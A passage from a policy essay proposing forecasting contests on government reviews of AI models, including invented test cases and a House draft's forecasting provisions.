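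Forecasters could answer several questions about each review, such as how many days it will take, what score the model will get and which conditions officials will attach. Because the answers would be related, three questions about one model would add less information than three separate rulings. The House draft from June contains a useful precedent in employment forecasting. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office, the Labor Department would publish forecasts of employment in occupations that AI may affect and keep a public archive of all the forecasts and their scores. The National Science Foundation would also run a forecasting prize every six months.

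Officials could get many more rulings by inventing cases. They might describe 30 imaginary models in full, including test scores and safeguards, and rule on each one in private. Forecasters would get the same descriptions and predict the rulings. Since forecasters would have all the facts that officials had, a poor score could come only from not understanding how officials decide. A poor forecast about a real model might just mean that its test results were secret. Officials would have to write new cases each time and withhold some of the answers, because a full set would show developers roughly where the limits lie. Officials might also rule differently on a real model, because its developer's chief executive could lobby the White House. If so, forecasters who did well on the invented cases would do worse on real ones, even when they had the same facts as officials.
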